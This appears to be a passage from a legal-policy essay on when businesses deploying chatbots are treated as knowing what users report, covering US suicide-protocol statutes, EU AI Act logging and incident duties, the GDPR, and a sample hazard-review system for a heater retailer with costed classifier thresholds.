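A state can sue over a company's general practices without proving what the company knew about any one user. Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's consumer-protection law, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Florida's statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The state can get an injunction without proving knowledge, and it can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. "Willful" includes cases where the company *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a company advertised that its chatbot recognizes users in crisis, but its own tests showed that the chatbot misses half of them, the state would rely on the advertisement and the tests. It wouldn't need to prove that anyone had read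 a particular user's messages.

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October also make claims about how it treats users in general. If the states win, OpenAI might have to change its systems for everyone, but a judgment wouldn't necessarily help a family prove what OpenAI knew about their child.

### Laws that depend on what the user expresses

Two states have avoided part of the knowledge problem by requiring companies to plan for suicidal messages. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations. An operator can't offer one without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

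New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires similar chatbots to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

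The crisis referral depends on what the user expresses, so an operator can't defend the lack of a protocol by arguing that no employee read the message. Software can provide the referral before the conversation ends, even if the company stores nothing. But one missed message doesn't necessarily break either law. If the protocol works for 98% of suicidal messages, the operator can argue that it maintained a protocol, and a court would have to decide how good the protocol has to be.

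Some of SB 243's protections for children still depend on what the operator knows. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A memory entry recording that a user is 16, like the one Adam's family alleges, would be good evidence of this knowledge, although the statute doesn't specify whether the operator knows something that only its software has recorded. New York requires operators to remind all users that they aren't talking to a human, so that duty doesn't depend on knowing a user's age.

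Neither law requires an operator to call the police or a parent, and their protocols cover suicide and self-harm rather than threats to other people. The laws would be relevant to a case like Adam's if it happened today, but they wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

### What about a business using another company's model?

These cases apply only partly to most deployers. OpenAI built the model, ran the product, stored the conversations and had employees who could ban the account. When a business deploys another company's model, these roles are usually split between the two companies.

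Suppose a customer tells the heater retailer's assistant, "My landlord won't fix the heating, so I'm going to kill him tonight." Unlike a report of a melted plug, this message may set off the provider's usage-policy classifier. The provider may then have the flagged message but not the customer's name, while the retailer has the name and address but hasn't noticed the threat. If the provider sends an alert and one of the retailer's employees reads it, the retailer is in roughly the position OpenAI was allegedly in with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If nobody looks, the retailer's position is closer to OpenAI's in *Joshi*.

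Even a retailer that knows about the death threat probably has no duty to warn the landlord, because selling someone a heater creates a much weaker relationship than a therapist has with a patient. An employee who reads the threat should still call the police, and the law generally allows it. In the case of the melted plug, the retailer clearly has duties about dangerous products, but it is unclear whether it knew about the danger.

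Some deployers already owe duties to people because of their relationship with them. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom. If a university's advising chatbot receives a threat against a chemistry class, the university therefore has a much weaker argument than the retailer that the threat is not its responsibility. A court could ask whether the university should have had a way to get the message to someone who could act on it.

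A therapy clinic that uses a chatbot for intake is closer still to *Tarasoff*. If the chatbot passes a patient's threat to the therapist, who believes it, the therapist probably has to act as if the patient had said it in person. If the chatbot doesn't pass the threat on, California's statute may protect the therapist, because the therapist can't believe a threat without hearing about it. The statute might not protect the clinic from a claim that it was careless in choosing an intake system that didn't pass on death threats.

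Whether the companion chatbot laws apply also depends on how the deployer uses the model. Both laws exclude chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so the heater assistant is probably exempt. A startup that builds an AI friend on another company's model is not exempt, because California defines the operator as whoever makes the companion chatbot platform available to users. The startup would need its own protocol for suicidal messages even if it had no access to the provider's classifier scores.

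## What logging, review and escalation would these rules require?

To satisfy most of these rules, a deployer would need a system that picks out the few kinds of statement that trigger a legal duty, sends them to a suitable employee within about a working day, and deletes most of the rest. Nobody would have to read every chat. No single law requires all of this. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems, and the EU has just postponed those duties.

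### Logs and incidents under the EU AI Act

High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The heater retailer's support assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, so these duties are only a guide to good practice for the retailer.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor the system in use. But the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data most systems should record. A log of AI job interviews might therefore record the time and outcome of each interview but not what the applicant told the system.

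Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If their contract is vague, each may assume that the other has the logs.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign competent people to oversee it. The article sets two triggers for reporting problems. A deployer with "reason to consider" that normal use of the system may create a risk must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A deployer that has "identified" a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.

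Suppose an applicant tells an employer's interview system that the system rejects everyone with a Turkish name. If no employee reads the message, the employer can argue fairly well that it hasn't identified an incident. It would be harder for the employer to argue that it had no reason to consider there was a risk, because it had a duty to monitor the system and several such messages would be a good reason.

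Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. Under the draft, changing log files may also count as altering the system, which a provider can't do during an investigation without first telling the authorities. Nightly deletion might count as such a change. It is unclear whether the Commission has finalized this guidance, which the Act required by August 2025.

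The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 12, 19 and 26 from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. It did so partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were appointed late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

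Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the section that classifies systems as high-risk, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so it is hard to see how a provider could breach Article 73 before December 2027.

Since December 2, 2026, EU providers can't market an AI system that foreseeably generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards. In explaining the ban, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say providers must also correct "observed or reported misuse". If a provider invites users to report problems to its chatbot, misuse described there should count as reported even if no employee has read the message.

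### What the GDPR lets a company keep

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits these logs. A company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data. It can process only the data that purpose requires, and must delete or anonymize the data when it is no longer needed. A possible future lawsuit is too vague a purpose for keeping every chat indefinitely.

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, which gives them a purpose for retaining the data. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls this minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A careful company would keep the event log for six months and remove names and personal details that it doesn't need for monitoring.

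The heater retailer can cite product safety, though not the AI Act, as its reason for keeping hazard reports. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a register of complaints about dangerous products, and lets them keep the personal data in it for up to five years. A retailer can make a similar case for its hazard reports, but not for the other 9,995 chats a day. Reports of injuries need extra care because "it burned my hand" is health data, which companies can process only on narrower grounds, such as handling legal claims.

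The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A review system for the heater retailer

The retailer should first list the statements that matter to it and decide what happens to each. Some don't need a person to handle them.

| What the customer writes | What the software does at once | Who sees it, and how soon |
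|---|---|---|
| The plug melted | Tells the customer to unplug the heater and asks for the model number | Product-safety officer, by the next working day |
| I can see someone else's order | Asks for a screenshot | Privacy officer, the same day, including weekends |
| Stop calling me | Adds the number to the do-not-call list | Nobody, unless the update fails |
| I'm going to sue you | Stops deletion of the chat | A lawyer, by the next working day |
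| I'm going to kill him tonight | Gives emergency numbers | An employee on call, within minutes |

The assistant can look for these statements during the chat and use a tool to open a safety report, and a separate classifier can read each chat after it ends. The assistant can ask questions while the customer is still there, while the classifier can catch a hazard that the assistant missed while handling a refund. If the assistant misses 20% of hazards and the classifier misses 10%, both would miss 2%, provided their errors are independent. They won't be entirely independent, since both may miss a vague report such as "the end went soft".

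The software then fills in a short record with the date, the model number, any injuries, the customer's contact details and the exact sentence that caused the flag. It copies the sentence word for word because a summary might leave out any mention of melting.

Next, an employee has to look at the record. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove human oversight. Evidence of oversight includes a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. The retailer could name a safety officer who can halt sales of a heater without asking the sales team. If nobody opened a record by the end of the next working day, the software would alert a deputy, and a few hours later the head of operations. The officer would mark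 each record as a hazard, a false alarm or unclear, and give a one-sentence reason.

These entries will show when the retailer learned of each danger, which may hurt it in court. But most product-safety deadlines run from when the retailer should have known of the danger, so leaving out the entries wouldn't delay them.

The retailer could delete ordinary chats after 30 days and false alarms after 90. Keeping ordinary chats for 30 days means that once the officer confirms one melted plug, an engineer can search the past month for others that the classifier missed. The retailer could keep confirmed hazard reports for up to five years. It would then keep about 1,640 of each year's 3.65 million chats long term.

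### What accuracy costs

The classifier described earlier catches 90% of hazard reports and produces about 104 flags a day, of which only four or five are real. If recording a decision adds a minute to the earlier estimate of two minutes per flag, review takes about five hours a day. The system still misses one real report every two days.

The retailer can change these numbers by moving the classifier's threshold. The detection and false alarm rates below are invented but plausible:

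| Setting | Real reports caught | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Review time a day | Missed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 40 minutes | Three every two days |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 1% | 104 | 5 hours | One every two days |
| Low threshold | 98% | 5% | 505 | 25 hours | One every 10 days |
| Low threshold, then a stronger model checks each flag | 96% | 0.5% | 55 | 2.7 hours | One every five days |

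Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches one more real report a day for about four and a half hours of extra work. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 50 hours of extra work for each additional real report, because almost all the new flags are false.

The last row assumes that the stronger model keeps 98% of the real reports and discards 90% of the false alarms. On those assumptions, this design misses fewer real reports and takes less staff time than the middle threshold, and running the stronger model on 505 chats should cost only a few dollars a day. This is probably the best design for most companies.

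If customers report a melted plug on this heater model once every 20 days, a system that detects 90% of reports has only a 1% chance of missing the first two, assuming its errors are independent. The retailer will therefore probably discover a defect in the product line within a few weeks, but that doesn't help a customer whose message the system missed and who is still using the heater.

It is also hard to measure how many reports the system misses. At the middle threshold, only about one unflagged chat in 20,000 contains a hazard, so an employee who read 100 of them a day would find a missed report about every 200 days. The retailer would do better to test the system on 100 known hazard messages. If it caught 90, its true detection rate for messages like those would probably be between 83% and 94%. Real customers may phrase hazards differently, so the retailer should add every missed report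 it later discovers to the test set.

### What would a court make of a known miss rate?

Suppose the system misses a customer's message and the heater later burns down the customer's house. The customer's lawyer obtains the test results, which show that the retailer knew it was missing one report every two days.

The retailer has only a general estimate, like YouTube's estimate of how much of its traffic was copyrighted, so it doesn't have actual knowledge of the missed message. Willful blindness is also unlikely unless someone chose the threshold to avoid confirming a suspected defect, because the retailer was trying to find these messages.

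The claim would be negligence, and the parties would dispute the threshold. Since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), many US courts have compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. At $40 an hour, moving from the middle to the low threshold costs about $2,000 for each additional report. If one missed report in 500 leads to a $1 million fire, each miss has an expected cost of $2,000, so the retailer could defend either setting. But it would struggle to explain why it didn't add the stronger model, which would have found more reports with less work. A plaintiff who can identify a better and cheaper design has a much stronger case than one who can show only that the system was imperfect.

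The retailer couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted this particular miss. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it, because the legal test is only whether a company could foresee the kind of harm.

Under Perrier's approach, the retailer would have gained nothing by skipping the test, because Perrier would count both failing to validate a system and relying on one with known poor results as failures to know. Juries may be less consistent. In experiments with mock jurors published in 2000, W. Kip Viscusi found that people tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of safety against the risk to lives. This is a serious problem because it discourages the kind of analysis that the negligence test calls for. The retailer can reduce the risk of such punishment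 by recording what it did about the misses as well as what fixing them would cost.

Company directors also have a reason to want these figures, because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, they have a duty to maintain systems that report material risks to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety. The directors of a heater company should similarly ask how many fire reports its systems miss. They should also ask which AI tools employees are using without approval, since no review system will cover a chatbot that management doesn't know about.

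### Dividing logs and alerts by contract

When another company supplies the model, the contract should normally make the retailer responsible for storing the chats, because the retailer knows who its customers are and owes them most of the duties. The provider should keep only what it needs to prevent abuse. Forbidding the provider to train on the chats also helps both companies defend against claims that the provider is eavesdropping.

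Both companies should use the same identification number for each conversation. Otherwise, the provider might warn the retailer about a death threat that the retailer can't trace to a customer. The provider should send alerts to an address that the retailer's staff monitor, within a fixed time, perhaps an hour for threats to life and 24 hours for everything else. The contract should also require the provider's reviewers to tell the retailer about any danger they see in a chat. The retailer needs to know regardless, and if the provider is its agent, a court might treat the retailer as knowing what the reviewers learned.

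The contract should also require notice before the provider replaces the model, so that the retailer has time to repeat its test. A detection rate of 90% measured on last year's model may not hold for the new one. The contract should let the retailer suspend deletion when a lawsuit is likely, and allow for orders from regulators. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain data. Its new powers mainly cover companies that build both the model and the system that runs on it, so they are more relevant to a company like OpenAI than to the retailer.

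The EU's AI Act makes part of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU added breaches of this duty to those punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

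The retailer and the provider can agree by contract which of them pays for a failure, but the contract can't cancel the retailer's duties to customers and regulators. A small retailer will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, so its own settings, such as whether it stores chats and whether the assistant can open a safety ticket, will matter more than anything it could negotiate.

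### When should the law treat the company as knowing?

Lawmakers and courts could treat a deployer as knowing what a message says once a person reads it, once software flags or acts on it, or if a reasonable review would have found it. The table shows how many real hazards a day the retailer would be treated as knowing about under each rule. It assumes that a reasonable review uses the middle threshold and has staff check every flag.

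| What the retailer does | Knowledge when a person reads | Knowledge when software flags | Knowledge of what a reasonable review would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier, and nobody reads the chats | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Uses a classifier but nobody reads the flags | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Uses a classifier and staff read every flag | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The retailer gains by looking less in every column except the last. If knowledge requires a human reader, the retailer can avoid it by telling staff not to open the flags, and the only obstacle is the fairly narrow doctrine of willful blindness. If a flag is enough to count as knowledge, the retailer can avoid it by never installing a classifier.

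A rule that depends on whether a person has read the message is predictable, costs nothing to comply with, and gives companies no reason to search private conversations. It suits crimes and libel claims, where the law judges whether people acted dishonestly, but it works poorly for product safety, because a melted plug is equally dangerous whether or not anyone has read about it.

A rule based on flags is easy to apply because the log records the exact minute each flag was raised. But at the middle threshold, the rule would treat the retailer as learning of about 104 hazards a day, roughly 100 of which don't exist. The rule works better when the software acts on a fact, such as when an assistant saves a user's age and adjusts its answers to it.

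The reasonable review rule gives the best incentives but is the least certain, because a company can't be sure in advance which threshold a court will accept, and judges may be influenced by hindsight. The workload is manageable for companies with few chats. A shop with 100 chats a day would get about one flag, which takes three minutes to review. Searching for more subjects takes more staff time. If the retailer searched for six kinds of statement with similar error rates, its staff would read about 600 chats a day, or 6% of the total.

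One objection to these rules is that they require surveillance, and it is much stronger for some chatbots than for others. A customer who reports a melted plug wants the shop to know, but someone who tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be doing so because no person is listening. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* argued that a therapist's duty to warn would deter patients from speaking openly or seeking treatment. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, which is some evidence that people hold back when they feel watched. Government spying is more frightening than a company's safety team, so the effect on chatbot users may be smaller, but the users who fall silent could be the ones most in need of help.

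What counts as a reasonable review should therefore depend on what people use the chatbot for. For a retailer's support chat, the review should include a person checking probable reports of fires and shocks. For a companion chatbot, it might rely mostly on software that responds to the user directly, with people reading conversations only when someone's life appears to be in immediate danger.

Flags could still have a role under this rule. A legislature could give a company one working day to examine a flag, then treat the company as knowing what an employee would have seen by examining it. The company wouldn't count as knowing about a hazard that was flagged by mistake. Companies could escape the deadline by switching off their classifiers, so the legislature would also have to require a reasonable system for detecting the dangers that their customers are likely to report.
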